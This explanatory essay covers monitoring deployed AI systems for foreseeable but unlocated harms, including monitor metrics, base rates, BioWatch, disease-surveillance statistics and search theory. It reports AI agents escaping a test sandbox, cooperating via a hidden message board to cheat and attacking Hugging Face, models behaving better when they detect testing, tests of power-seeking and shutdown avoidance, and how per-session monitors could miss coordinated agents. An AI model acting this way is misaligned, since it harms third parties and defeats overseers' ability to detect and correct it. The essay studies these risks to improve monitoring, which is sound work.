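# Monitoring AI deployments for known risks whose time, route and place are unknown

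## Risks known in kind but not in time, route or place

Developers test AI systems before release and increasingly monitor them afterwards. Monitoring means examining a running system's activity to notice harm and act on it. The monitor may be a person, a written rule or another AI model. A deployment is any running use of the system, including a public product, use inside the company that built it, or a test run in which the system has access to real tools. Tests before release are not enough on their own. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons: such tests mostly take place in controlled settings, a model can respond differently to the same input, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

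Much of the harm that monitors look for is foreseeable. A company that offers a chatbot to the public can be sure that some users will ask it for help with fraud. A company that runs AI agents (systems that use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out tasks of many steps) can expect that one of them will eventually exceed its permissions. Neither company can predict when the harm will occur, through what sequence of steps, or in which session (one continuous run of the system on a task or conversation). A risk is known but unlocated if people foresee the kind of harm but not its time, route or place. One of those unknowns is enough to meet the definition, and many risks have all three.

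A risk is easier to guard against when the developer knows where it could occur. If an agent can do damage only by sending a payment, and every payment passes through one function, the developer can require a person's approval at that function and leave the rest of the agent's work alone. If the developer doesn't know where the damage could occur, they have to spread limited attention over much more of the agent's work. A danger nobody has thought of is even harder to guard against, because the developer has nothing in particular to look for.

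### Situational and fundamental surprise

Most of the literature that distinguishes unlocated dangers from unimagined ones is about war. Shapira (2025), in *Early Warning Revisited*, traces the usual terms, situational and fundamental surprise, to Zvi Lanir's 1983 work on Israel's intelligence failure before the 1973 Yom Kippur War. In a situational surprise, an adversary does something unexpected that still fits the victim's understanding of the world, while in a fundamental surprise that understanding turns out to be wrong.

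*Fundamental On Situational Surprise* (Wears and Webb, 2011) lists four criteria Lanir used to distinguish situational from fundamental surprise. A fundamental surprise refutes basic beliefs about how things work, while a situational one is compatible with them. Nobody can define what to be alert for before a fundamental surprise. Advance information would avert a situational surprise, but in the fundamental case the information is itself the surprise. People also learn readily from situational surprises and with difficulty from fundamental ones. By these criteria, a known risk whose time, route and place are unknown should produce only situational surprise, because the people monitoring for it already believe in the danger and can say roughly what it looks like.

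Real events can be hard to classify. Lanir held that the 1973 war was a fundamental surprise for Israel because it showed that the country's image of its own military and social strength was false. Bar, a former Israeli intelligence officer, classes the same war as a situational surprise in *Intelligence and the “Unknown Unknown”* (2025), because the two attacking armies were the main thing Israeli intelligence was watching. They disagree because Bar considers whether the threat was on the list of things to watch, while Lanir considers whether the event overturned what people believed about themselves.

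Both kinds of surprise can also occur in the same incident. Wears and Webb describe a large academic hospital that lost nearly all its computing for 67 hours. A network component had failed, and because the hospital had been through a similar breakdown 13 years earlier, staff treated this one as a familiar kind of failure. The system then would not restart, because years earlier an abandoned project had left hidden modules in it and changed the permissions on the start-up files. The IT staff had believed they understood their own system, so this discovery was a fundamental surprise to them. Most of the organisation continued to blame the failed component, an explanation that was easier to grasp and had come first.

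### Strategic and tactical warning

Intelligence services have a second pair of terms for what the watchers know beforehand. Davis (2003), in *Strategic Warning*, written for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, defines tactical warning as the effort to identify when, where and how a specific attack will come. Strategic warning describes the danger in general terms, well before any sign of a particular incident, to help officials decide what to prepare for. Shapira reports that two Israeli writers, Hershkovitz and Simantov, add an operational level between the two, where a force acts on a warning by carrying out an existing plan.

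An AI company has strategic warning when a test shows that a new model can write working attack code, and tactical warning when an alert shows that a particular session is attacking a particular server. A company that knows of a risk but not when, where or by what route it will occur has only strategic warning. Davis describes much the same position, in which analysts judge a danger plausible and highly damaging but "retain important doubts" about its timing, location and method.

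Davis compares this to a homeowner who cannot know when or how a burglar will come. Lighting deters some burglars, good locks keep others out, and an alarm makes those who get in leave sooner. The homeowner can take these measures without predicting the night of a break-in, but may be reluctant to pay for them without being sure that one will ever happen. Davis thinks governments are reluctant for the same reason. On his reading of the public record, American officials before 11 September 2001 had received and believed strategic warning of a major al-Qaeda attack inside the country, but did not take protective measures to match.

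Bar suggests that the same attacks may count as a fundamental surprise, because American intelligence requirements did not include hijacked airliners used as weapons. The two accounts are compatible. A major attack in the United States was a known risk with an unknown date and location, but the requirements did not list this method of attack. Whether a risk counts as known therefore depends on how specifically one describes it. The same difficulty arises with AI agents, as discussed below.

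### A deployment with a million sessions a day

A hypothetical deployment handles one million sessions a day, ten of them harmful. The developer knows that some sessions are harmful, but not how many or which ones. If one person could read 200 sessions in a working day, reading them all would take 5,000 people. The developer therefore needs automated monitors, and the following terms describe how well these monitors perform.

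| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How common harmful cases are among all cases | Ten in a million, or 0.001% |
| Coverage | The share of activity that a monitor examines at all | 60%, if it examines 600,000 sessions |
| Recall | The share of harmful cases examined that the monitor flags | 50%, if it examines six harmful sessions and flags three |
| False alarm rate | The share of harmless cases examined that the monitor flags | 0.1%, if it flags one in every thousand harmless sessions it examines |
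| Precision | The share of alerts that are true | The three true alerts, divided by all alerts that day |
| Detection delay | The time from the start of a harmful activity to its recognition | Five hours, if a session turns harmful at 09:00 and a reviewer recognises it at 14:00 |

These measures have different denominators, so we can infer little about one from another. With a recall of 50% and the coverage in the table, the monitor catches three of the day's ten harmful sessions rather than five, because it checks only six of them.

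### From sensor to response

Monitoring for harmful acts and responding to them takes six steps. A sensor records activity, such as prompts, commands or network traffic. A score rates how suspicious the recorded activity is. A threshold determines which scores need attention. A score above the threshold triggers an alert, a reviewer judges the alert, and a response follows, such as stopping the session or closing an account.

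Each link can miss harmful cases, and the losses multiply. If each of the six links passes on nine in ten of the harmful cases that reach it, which would be a respectable record for any one link, then about 53% (0.9⁶) make it through all six. Roughly five of the ten harmful sessions in the example would get a response.

Rao and colleagues supply the broadest evidence on where practitioners see the weak links. Their report, number AI 800-4 in a series from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), appeared in March 2026. It draws on three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff of more than ten federal agencies, and on 87 papers. The authors sort monitoring into six categories by what it measures:

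- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended;
- operations, or whether the infrastructure delivers a steady service;
- human factors, or how people and the system interact;
- security against attack and misuse;
- compliance with laws and rules;
- large-scale impacts on people.

A risk known in kind but not in time, route or place can fall under any of these categories, because they don't specify how much the people monitoring know about those three things. The authors generally find that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary are still "nascent". Their evidence is anonymous workshop remarks and excerpts from papers, so it indicates which difficulties people report but not how often each one leads to a missed risk.

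Monitoring often covers only part of how AI is used. Participants in the NIST workshops described logs scattered across distributed infrastructure, employees who use AI services through personal accounts, and outside applications that don't reveal what they do with a model's output. A model's developer often learns how customers use it only if the customers monitor that use and share the information. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue in *Position* that governments should combine data on how firms integrate models, how people use the applications, and what incidents and effects follow. Workshop participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. Bar finds the same habit in intelligence services, where it reinforces itself because a service collects information on the threats it knows about, and that information confirms its view of what the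 threats are.

A harmful session can receive a low score. Developers need cases they know to be harmful or harmless to build and check a scoring method, but Rao and colleagues report that in live use such labels often come late, are expensive or do not exist. They also cite the concern that a system may behave well because it detects that it is being observed. A developer who raises the threshold for review to reduce reviewers' workload also accepts that some harmful sessions will score just below it. Participants asked for guidance on where to set such thresholds.

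An alert can go to people who are not responsible for the problem; one participant still did not know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. A reviewer who receives the right alert may misjudge it or never get to it, because people cannot always keep up with the speed and complexity of what they oversee. Even a correct judgement may lead to no action; one participant called it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Each step after the alert also adds to the detection delay, so a session that a monitor flags within seconds can still run for hours.

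### A hard case: agents that escape and agents that cooperate

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had foreseen that agents might escape. OpenAI (2026) writes in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the controls around the test environment were meant partly to prevent uncontrolled outbound network activity. Earlier in July, according to the technology news site The Stack, an OpenAI engineer had told a conference that overzealous models might try to take full control of the machine they ran on. Up to this point, the case fits the definition of a known but unlocated risk, because OpenAI had identified the harm but did not know when an escape would happen or through which flaw.

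The cooperation among the agents fits this category less well. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI calls the coordination unexpected and now advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated cyber operations need continuous human direction or are limited by an individual attacker's attention. Cotra, one of the outside investigators, at first thought that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one agent had spawned several helpers (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026). According to a curation notice in the LessWrong discussion of the investigation, people had long predicted deceptive and ruthless pursuit of arbitrary goals, but the notice's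 writer had made no accurate predictions of the details.

The event meets some of Lanir's criteria for each kind of surprise. It refuted the working belief that agents in separate environments would act separately. Yet someone could have said in advance what to watch for, since messages between supposedly isolated agents are easy to name, and knowing of them early would probably have helped prevent the attack. The classification also depends on the observer. An internal OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity in May, but the leaders responsible for detection and response were still unaware of it in early July. The closest parallel is the hospital case. The escape was a situational surprise, but it included a more fundamental one about how many agents could act together.

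A group of agents may do harm in portions too small for a monitor to notice. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion fears that no individual transcript will make such coordination obvious, in which case a monitor that scores sessions one at a time would pass every member of the group. In July, however, individual transcripts contained many signs of harm. OpenAI later ran the automatic review system from its products over a set of them and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Although this was the company's own test, made with hindsight, it suggests that a monitor looking for any unauthorised access to other systems could have raised the alarm without anyone having imagined 700 agents working together. It also suggests that developers do better to define the harms they watch for broadly than to tie them to one expected scenario.

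## What an alert and a silence each prove when harm is rare

Suppose the developer of the million-session deployment installs a better monitor that examines every session. Its recall is 90%, so it flags nine of the day's ten harmful sessions. Its false alarm rate is 0.1%, so it also flags about 1,000 of the day's 999,990 harmless sessions. Reviewers therefore receive about 1,009 alerts a day, of which nine are true, so the monitor's precision is about 0.9%.

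When harm is rare, most of a monitor's alerts can be false even if it is 90% or 99% accurate. People tend to assume otherwise because they ignore how rare the harm is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much an alert should raise the probability of harm. Before any alert, the odds that a given session is harmful are 10 to 999,990, or roughly 1 to 100,000. The monitor flags 90% of harmful sessions and 0.1% of harmless ones, so an alert is 900 times as likely if the session is harmful. Multiplying the odds by 900 gives 900 to 100,000, so the probability that a flagged session is harmful is again about 0.9%.

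By the same arithmetic, raising recall to 100% would add one true alert a day and bring precision to only 1%. For half its alerts to be true, the monitor would have to raise no more than nine false alarms per million harmless sessions.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks. He imagined a small site that logs a million records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be true. If it caught only 70% of the intrusion records at the same false alarm rate, 58% of its alerts would be true. Axelsson doubted that detectors could reach a rate that low and still catch at least half of the intrusions, because a rule broad enough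 to catch variants of an attack also flags more innocent activity. He also expected the problem to worsen, since faster computers would write more records without a matching rise in intrusions.

Axelsson assumed his inputs because figures on real intrusions were hard to find. He also believed that a security officer would soon learn to ignore a detector that was usually wrong. He did not test this, but his arithmetic does not depend on it.

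A precision of 0.9% can still be useful. With this monitor, about five reviewers instead of 5,000 can find nine of the ten harmful sessions, because they read only the 1,009 sessions it flags. Whether the precision is good enough depends on what follows an alert. If a reviewer reads each flagged session, a false alert takes a few minutes of work. If each alert automatically closes a user's account, the developer would shut out about 1,000 innocent users a day along with the nine guilty ones.

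### A second check

The usual remedy is to check the alerts again before anyone acts on them. The second check runs on only about 1,009 sessions, so the developer can use a slow method that takes more compute, such as a large model that reads each session in full. Suppose this check has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. On average, it keeps 8.1 of the nine true alerts and about ten of the 1,000 false ones. Precision rises from 0.9% to about 45%, and one reviewer can read the remaining 18 alerts in a tenth of a day.

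The second check also misses some of the harmful sessions that the first one caught. Total recall falls to 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so about two harmful sessions a day get through instead of one.

These figures assume that the two checks make mistakes independently, but the sessions that one check misclassifies are often the ones another is most likely to misclassify. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 false alerts come from security professionals testing their own systems, and both checks classify their work as an attack. The second check then passes all 100, plus 1% of the other 900, or 109 in total. Precision is now about 7% instead of 45%. Testing the second check on ordinary sessions would not have revealed this, because those 100 sessions are only one in ten thousand of the day's traffic. The developer has to measure the second check on the false alerts that the first one produces.

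If both checks miss the same 10% of harmful sessions, the second discards none of the harmful sessions that the first caught, and total recall stays at 90%. To miss less, a developer may instead want an alert whenever either check flags a session. If the checks make independent mistakes and both examine every session, this raises recall to 99% but produces about 11,000 false alerts a day. If they miss the same sessions, recall stays at 90%, and the developer gets extra false alerts without catching any more harmful sessions. A single cause can also disable both checks at once, a common-cause failure of the kind discussed later.

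### The BioWatch air sensors

BioWatch, a US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) programme, has sampled city air for biological weapons since 2003. About 600 collectors draw air through filters, and laboratories test the filters for the DNA of five dangerous agents. If a screening test is positive, the laboratory runs several more tests for other parts of the same agent's DNA, and declares an alert only if this verification is also positive.

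The programme declared 149 alerts from 2003 to 2014, according to *Biosurveillance* (2015), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Officials linked none of them to an attack or to any threat to public health. Laboratories had analysed millions of samples, according to an evaluation by the National Academies, so fewer than one sample in ten thousand led to an alert. But if there was no attack to find, every alert would be false, however careful the tests were.

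The same error occurred in both screening and verification. All 149 alerts came from the tests for two of the agents, the bacteria *Brucella* and *Francisella tularensis*. Most came from the test for *F. tularensis*, and GAO reports that experts attribute these to a harmless relative that lives naturally in the environment. Before BioWatch, scientists had no reason to find out how common such relatives were. Laboratories were using tests from the same federal health agency for both steps, and the relative's DNA could pass both. Scientific American's *U.S. Bioterror Detection Program Comes Under Scrutiny* points out that the tests correctly detected traces of DNA from organisms that were really there. The alerts were false only as evidence of an attack, but some public health officials became hesitant to rely on the system.

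DHS dropped the *Brucella* test in 2008, after health officials moved that agent to a lower threat category. In 2011 and 2012, it made the criterion for a positive result stricter and adopted a military programme's screening tests, which targeted different DNA. It also added verification tests that could distinguish dangerous *Francisella* from its harmless relatives. BioWatch declared five alerts in 2012 and none in the next two years. GAO did not attribute the drop to the changes, because the yearly count had already varied between four and 31 without explanation. DHS also could not expect a permanent solution, since bacteria evolve and new relatives appear.

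BioWatch still operated in 32 metropolitan areas in 2025, according to DHS's *CWMD 2025 Statistics*. DHS had planned a successor with faster sensors, but pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can produce signals similar to those of a biological agent. Officials hoped an anomaly-detection algorithm would filter out the resulting false alarms. HSToday reported in 2021 that GAO thought it was too early to tell whether adding this second check would work.

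The two years without an alert are as hard to interpret as the years with many. A stricter criterion generally reduces false alarms but also makes a test less sensitive, and GAO found that DHS lacked reliable information about how well BioWatch could detect an attack. Officials said it would detect one large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but they had set no performance requirements against which to judge their test results, and nobody can test the system by releasing live agents into a city's air. Without knowing the system's recall, DHS could not say how strongly the lack of alerts indicated that no attack had occurred.

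### What clean tests prove

A session that raises no alert is almost certainly harmless, but the lack of an alert is only weak evidence of that. In the example, about 999,000 sessions a day raise no alert, and only one of them is harmful. If the monitor broke and flagged nothing, 99.999% of sessions would still be harmless, because harm is so rare. Axelsson calls this the base-rate fallacy in reverse.

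Silence over many sessions is more informative. Suppose a developer picks *n* sessions at random, examines them thoroughly and finds no harm. If a share *r* of all sessions is harmful, the chance that one randomly chosen session is clean is 1 − *r*, and the chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The higher the harm rate, the less likely a clean sample becomes. The 95% upper bound is the harm rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

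(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is about −*r*, so *r* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The numerator depends on the confidence level, so *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (2004) recommends a more general formula. For 99% confidence, the numerator is about 4.6 instead of 3.

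If 10,000 tests come back clean, the rule puts the upper bound at 3/10,000, or 0.03%. In a deployment with a million sessions a day, that still allows up to 300 harmful sessions a day. The true number in the example is ten, and a random sample of 10,000 sessions would miss all ten about 90% of the time. To lower the bound to ten a day, the developer would need about 300,000 clean tests.

The rule is common in medicine, where a drug trial often ends without any cases of a feared side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review for people who work on drug safety, says that regulators also want companies to use the rule to assign a frequency to side effects found only after a drug goes on sale. The review warns that this can make such a side effect look more common than it is. The same warning applies to AI tests. With a clean sample, 300 harmful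 sessions a day is the upper limit at 95% confidence, and the true number may be far lower.

The rule also assumes that the grader catches all the harm in the test sessions. If the grader's recall is *R*, it finds harm at a rate of *rR*, and the bound rises to 3/(*nR*). With a recall of 50%, 10,000 clean tests are consistent with up to 600 harmful sessions a day, and with a recall of 10%, up to 3,000. If nobody knows the recall, the tests give no bound. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (2007) similarly advises readers of drug trials that report no serious side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

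Low coverage causes a separate problem. *Missing data as data* (2022) compares a city where 99% of residents report no burglary with one where only 10% do. In the second city, burglaries may be concentrated among the people who did not answer. Similarly, if a developer can test only the sessions in its own app, the bound covers only those sessions, not customers who reach the model by another route. And if a model behaves better when it detects a test, as some models can, even a very large clean sample may be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

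### The probability that a harm is absent

The rule of three gives an upper limit on how common a harm can be, but a developer may want to know whether it is happening at all, for example whether a new technique for getting past the model's safeguards has reached users. Veterinary epidemiologists face the same question when they decide whether a country is free of an animal disease, and they have developed a way to calculate the answer.

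Let *p* be the probability, before looking, that the disease is present, and *s* the chance that surveillance would detect it within a month if it were. There are two ways to get a silent month. The disease may be present and missed, which has probability *p*(1 − *s*), or it may be absent, which has probability 1 − *p*. The two add up to 1 − *ps*, so after a silent month the probability that the disease is present is

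*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*)

The calculation assumes that surveillance never produces a false positive, because officials investigate every positive result until they confirm or reject it. For an AI deployment with 1,000 false alerts a day, a silent month therefore has to mean one without a confirmed case.

The value of *s* depends on how widespread the harm is, so epidemiologists first fix a "design prevalence", the level of infection they want to be able to detect. A developer would need to do the same. The monitor in the previous section's table had 60% coverage and 50% recall, so it would have a 30% chance of flagging any one use of the technique. If users tried the technique three times in a month, and each use had an independent chance of being caught, the chance of at least one true alert would be about 66% (1 − 0.7³), compared with 30% if they tried it once. Silence is therefore weaker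 evidence against isolated harm than against widespread harm.

To calculate *s* for a real surveillance system, epidemiologists use a scenario tree, which multiplies the probabilities of the steps between an infection and its detection. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (2024) describes scenario trees as the current reference method for complex systems. Several sources of information can be combined in the same way as several uses of the technique. *Combining information from surveys of several species* (2011) assessed whether a tapeworm was absent from Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway by calculating the chance that surveys of five host species would all miss it. As with a pair of monitors, the calculated chance is too low if the surveys tend to miss the same infections.

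A disease that is absent this month can still arrive next month. If the monthly chance of a new introduction is *i*, the probability that the disease is present at the start of a month is the probability that it was present at the end of the previous month, plus *i* times the probability that it was absent. With *p* = 0.5, *s* = 0.6 and *i* = 5%, a run of silent months changes this probability as follows.

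| Silent month | Probability of presence before the month's result | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 28.6% |
| 2 | 32.1% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 9.2% |
| 4 | 13.7% | 6.0% |
| 6 | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| 9 | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Any later month | 8.3% | 3.5% |

The first few months of silence are very informative, but after that each month's silence only cancels out the new risk that has built up since the last one. The probability levels off at

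*i*(1 − *s*) / (*s*(1 − *i*))

which is about 3.5% here. It never reaches zero unless introductions stop or detection becomes perfect. The starting estimate *p* does not appear in this formula, so two people who disagree about it at the outset will eventually agree if they accept the same values for *s* and *i*. This makes the usual choice of 0.5 less arbitrary than it looks. The Nordic study used 0.5 even though nobody had ever recorded the tapeworm in any of the three countries.

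Raising *s* from 60% to 90% lowers the final level from 3.5% to about 0.6%. With an *s* of only 10%, the level would be 47%, however many silent months passed. Halving the introduction rate while keeping *s* at 60% lowers the level from 3.5% to 1.7%. For an AI developer, introductions include new tools, new model versions and new techniques that users share. No one has a reliable estimate of how often these bring a new harm.

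Even for animal disease, the introduction rate can be a guess. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants* (2026), a study of a sheep and goat disease in Georgia and Armenia, first used rates of 1% and 5% a year because no full risk assessment existed. Then the disease appeared in Georgia in March 2024, eight years after the previous outbreak. One introduction in eight years would be about 12% a year. A single interval is weak evidence, but it suggests even the higher guess may have been too low.

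Polio surveillance shows that silence can be weak evidence of absence when detection is poor. Watkins, Martin and colleagues (2009) studied Australia's system in *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*. Doctors report sudden limp paralysis in children under 15, and laboratories test the children's stools for the virus. At most about 2% of infections cause paralysis, and some cases go unreported or lack adequate samples. The authors estimated that the system had an 8.2% chance per month of detecting polio if one person in 100,000 had it, and a 0.9% chance if one in a million did.

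Starting from a 0.5 probability that Australia was free of polio, they found that five years without a detection would give 96.9% confidence that it was free at the higher prevalence, but only 56.5% at the lower one. They estimated the chance of a new introduction at about one in 360 a month. By the formula above, waiting longer would barely raise the first figure, and the second could never rise much above 70%.

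*Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) tests the method on a case with a known outcome. Nigeria recorded no wild polio for 23 months from July 2014, and officials came close to declaring the disease eliminated. From that silence, the model gave an 85% probability that the country was free of the virus. In July 2016, the virus was found in Borno state, where it had been circulating undetected. A second silence followed, and when officials certified elimination in August 2020, the model gave a probability of 98%.

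Nightingale and colleagues conclude that both results are consistent with what happened. This is fair, since an event with a 15% probability should sometimes occur, but two outcomes are too few to show whether the model's probabilities are accurate. The case is stronger evidence of how much depends on *s*. An earlier study, using data up to March 2015, had also put the probability of elimination at 84%, but it added that if polio had survived, a case would almost certainly appear by the end of that year. None appeared until the following July. That study made only a crude allowance for imperfect surveillance, whereas Nightingale and colleagues estimated detection separately for each of the country's 774 local districts and found that it varied widely.

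### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three gives all clean tests equal weight. But a model's responses vary, so a prompt that produced a safe answer in a test might produce a dangerous one on the hundredth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, uses this variation to get more information from a small test.

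The first step is to measure each test prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Researchers can estimate this by sampling many responses and counting those that show the behaviour, or they can calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the model. Most prompts have a tiny probability, but a few have a much larger one and account for much of the risk. Small probabilities also add up over many prompts. If users send 1,000 prompts that each have a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

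A deployment will include more extreme prompts than any in the test. The paper estimates how extreme they will be using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. It first converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). For many distributions, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts raises the highest expected score by about the same amount. The paper therefore fits a straight line through the ten highest scores in the test, extends it to the size of the deployment, and converts the result back into a probability.

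Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the elicitation probability is one in a million (10^-6) at the threshold for the riskiest 1% of prompts and one in ten thousand (10^-4) at the threshold for the riskiest 0.1%. Making the prompts ten times rarer has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, the exponent shrinks to 2.67 for the riskiest 0.01% and 1.78 for the riskiest 0.001%. The riskiest prompt in a deployment that receives 100,000 should then have a probability of about 1 in 60, far higher than any prompt in the test.

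Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts that asked Claude models for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared each forecast with the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. Underestimates give the developer false confidence. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the scores.

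The forecasts' average error was still 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, so some must have missed by at least that much. The method also relies on the ten highest scores, and a different random set of test prompts can produce a different line. Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but omits other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole responses and searched them for a telltale keyword, the forecasts correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest prompt would produce harmful instructions more than half the time.

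The forecasts were similarly accurate for a different kind of harm. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of instructions assigning a model to jobs such as sales or medical assistance, and used multiple-choice questions to measure how often it would choose to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points in the cases that matter most to a developer, where no instructions in the test had made the model more likely than not to choose the harmful answer. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what it would do in open-ended work.

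None of the experiments extended a forecast by more than a factor of 1,000, so a test of 1,000 prompts would support a forecast for only one day of the million-session deployment. A forecast for a year would extend the line several hundred times further, where nobody has checked it. The researchers believe the line would continue, but to test this they would have to generate millions or billions of prompts.

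All of these forecasts, like the rule of three, depend on the assumption that future prompts will resemble past ones. In the experiments, the test prompts and the deployment prompts came from the same source and differed only in number. Real attackers adapt their prompts to the model, and ordinary users find new uses for it as it improves. Running more tests of the old kind cannot fix this problem. Jones and colleagues suggest measuring elicitation probabilities continuously on real traffic after release and revising the forecast accordingly. That would make the forecast less dependent on old prompts, but they have not tested the idea.

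## Unknown place: dividing attention over a large deployment

A developer who measures harm in live traffic, as Jones and colleagues propose, has to decide which traffic to examine. A harm could occur in many places in a large deployment, such as products, customers, internal workloads, tools or single accounts. Monitoring each one costs money, and the developer seldom knows which of them contains the harm.

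Coverage and recall can differ from place to place, so overall detection is a sum. If a place accounts for a share *w* of all harm, and its monitor has coverage *c* and recall *R*, the developer detects this share of the total:

*w*₁*c*₁*R*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂*R*₂ + *w*₃*c*₃*R*₃ + …

Suppose half the harm occurs in a chat app, 30% among business customers who build on the model, and 20% among agents that the company runs internally. One monitor covers the whole app with 90% recall, another covers 60% of the business traffic with 50% recall, and nobody watches the internal agents. Together the monitors catch 45% + 9% + 0%, or 54%, of the harm. Perfect monitors for the app and the business customers would raise this only to 80%. Perfecting the app's monitor alone would add five points, while a monitor with 50% recall on all the internal agents would add ten. A later section describes a real gap of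 this kind, in which chain-of-thought monitoring, the reading of a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, did not cover research workloads.

### Where the next hour of searching adds most

Naval researchers faced a similar problem in the Second World War. Richardson's *Search Theory* (1986) traces the field to Bernard Koopman and his colleagues in a US Navy group that studied how to hunt submarines. Searchers later used the theory to look for a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain in 1966 and the submarine *Scorpion* in 1968, and the US Coast Guard adopted it for planning rescues at sea. Koopman's *The Theory of Search* (1957) presents work that first appeared in a confidential Navy report.

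Koopman assumed that if a target is in a given place, effort *z* spent there finds it with probability

1 − e^(−*Kz*)

where *K* measures how effective the searching is. Returns diminish under this law, because each further unit of effort finds the same fraction of whatever the earlier effort would have missed.

The same law applies to reading AI sessions. Suppose a new technique for getting past a model's safeguards appears in one chat-app session in 1,000, and reviewers always recognise it. The chance that *n* randomly chosen sessions include at least one example is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is very close to 1 − e^(−*n*/1,000). The first 1,000 sessions give a 63% chance of finding the technique, the second 1,000 add 23 points and the third add nine. The law applies when the aim is to find one example of a harm. If the aim is to catch every case, each further session is as useful to read as the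 last, until all have been read.

Now suppose the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the technique is circulating in the app and a 20% chance that it is circulating among business customers instead. In either place it would appear in one session in 1,000, and the reviewers have time to read 3,000 sessions. The value of reading one more session in a place is proportional to the probability that the technique is there and that earlier reading missed it. At the start, an app session is worth four times as much as a business session. If the technique is in the app, the reviewers have a one in four chance of missing it in the first 1,386 sessions they read there. If they haven't found it by then, a session is worth the same in both places, and they should divide the rest of their reading evenly.

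This plan assigns 2,193 sessions to the app and 807 to the business customers. It has an 82% chance of finding the technique, which no other division beats. Reading only app sessions would give 76%, and an even split would give 78%. Under the plan, one more session would raise the chance by about as much in either place. Otherwise, the reviewers could improve the plan by moving a session to the place where it would help more.

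The rule depends on diminishing returns. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) considered the exponential law fairly realistic for many military searches but not for others, and derived a more general condition for the best division. In an AI company, engineers may have to spend weeks building logs for a new product before anyone can read its sessions. The first hour of that work yields no findings, so a developer who compares only the next hour in each place will always prefer products that already have logs. The comparison has to include all the setup work for monitoring a new place. Richardson wrote in 1986 that problems in which moving between regions takes time or effort remained intractable in general, although a developer with only a few products can compare the options directly.

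### What a failed search says about the places left out

Suppose the reviewers instead read 2,300 sessions from the app and none from the business customers, and find nothing. If the technique was in the app, they had a 90% chance of finding it. The probability that it was in the app and they missed it is therefore 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%. The probability that it was among the business customers is still 20%. These are the only two possibilities left, so the developer divides each by their sum of 28%. The technique now has a 29% probability of being in the app and a 71% probability of being among the business customers.

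Because the search of the app found nothing, the problem is now more likely to be among the business customers, who were not being watched. If a second, equally thorough search of the app also finds nothing, that probability rises to 96%.

This calculation assumes that the technique is in one of the two places. If the developer had thought there was only a 50% chance that it existed at all, the starting probabilities would have been 40% for the app, 10% for the business customers and 50% for neither. After the first clean search, they become 6%, 16% and 78%. The technique is now less likely to exist at all, as in the calculation for animal diseases, but more likely than before to be among the business customers. Further clean searches of the app cannot reduce the overall probability below about 17%, because nobody has searched the business customers.

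A developer doesn't have to plan the whole search in advance. *Search strategy in a complex and dynamic environment* (2020), a study of the hunt for the missing airliner MH370, restates a result by Koopman. If a search fails and more effort becomes available, the searcher can update the probabilities and plan the next stage from them, with the same chance of success as if they had planned all the effort together. In the example, 1,386 clean sessions reduce the probability for the app from 80% to 50%, so the reviewers should then divide their reading evenly.

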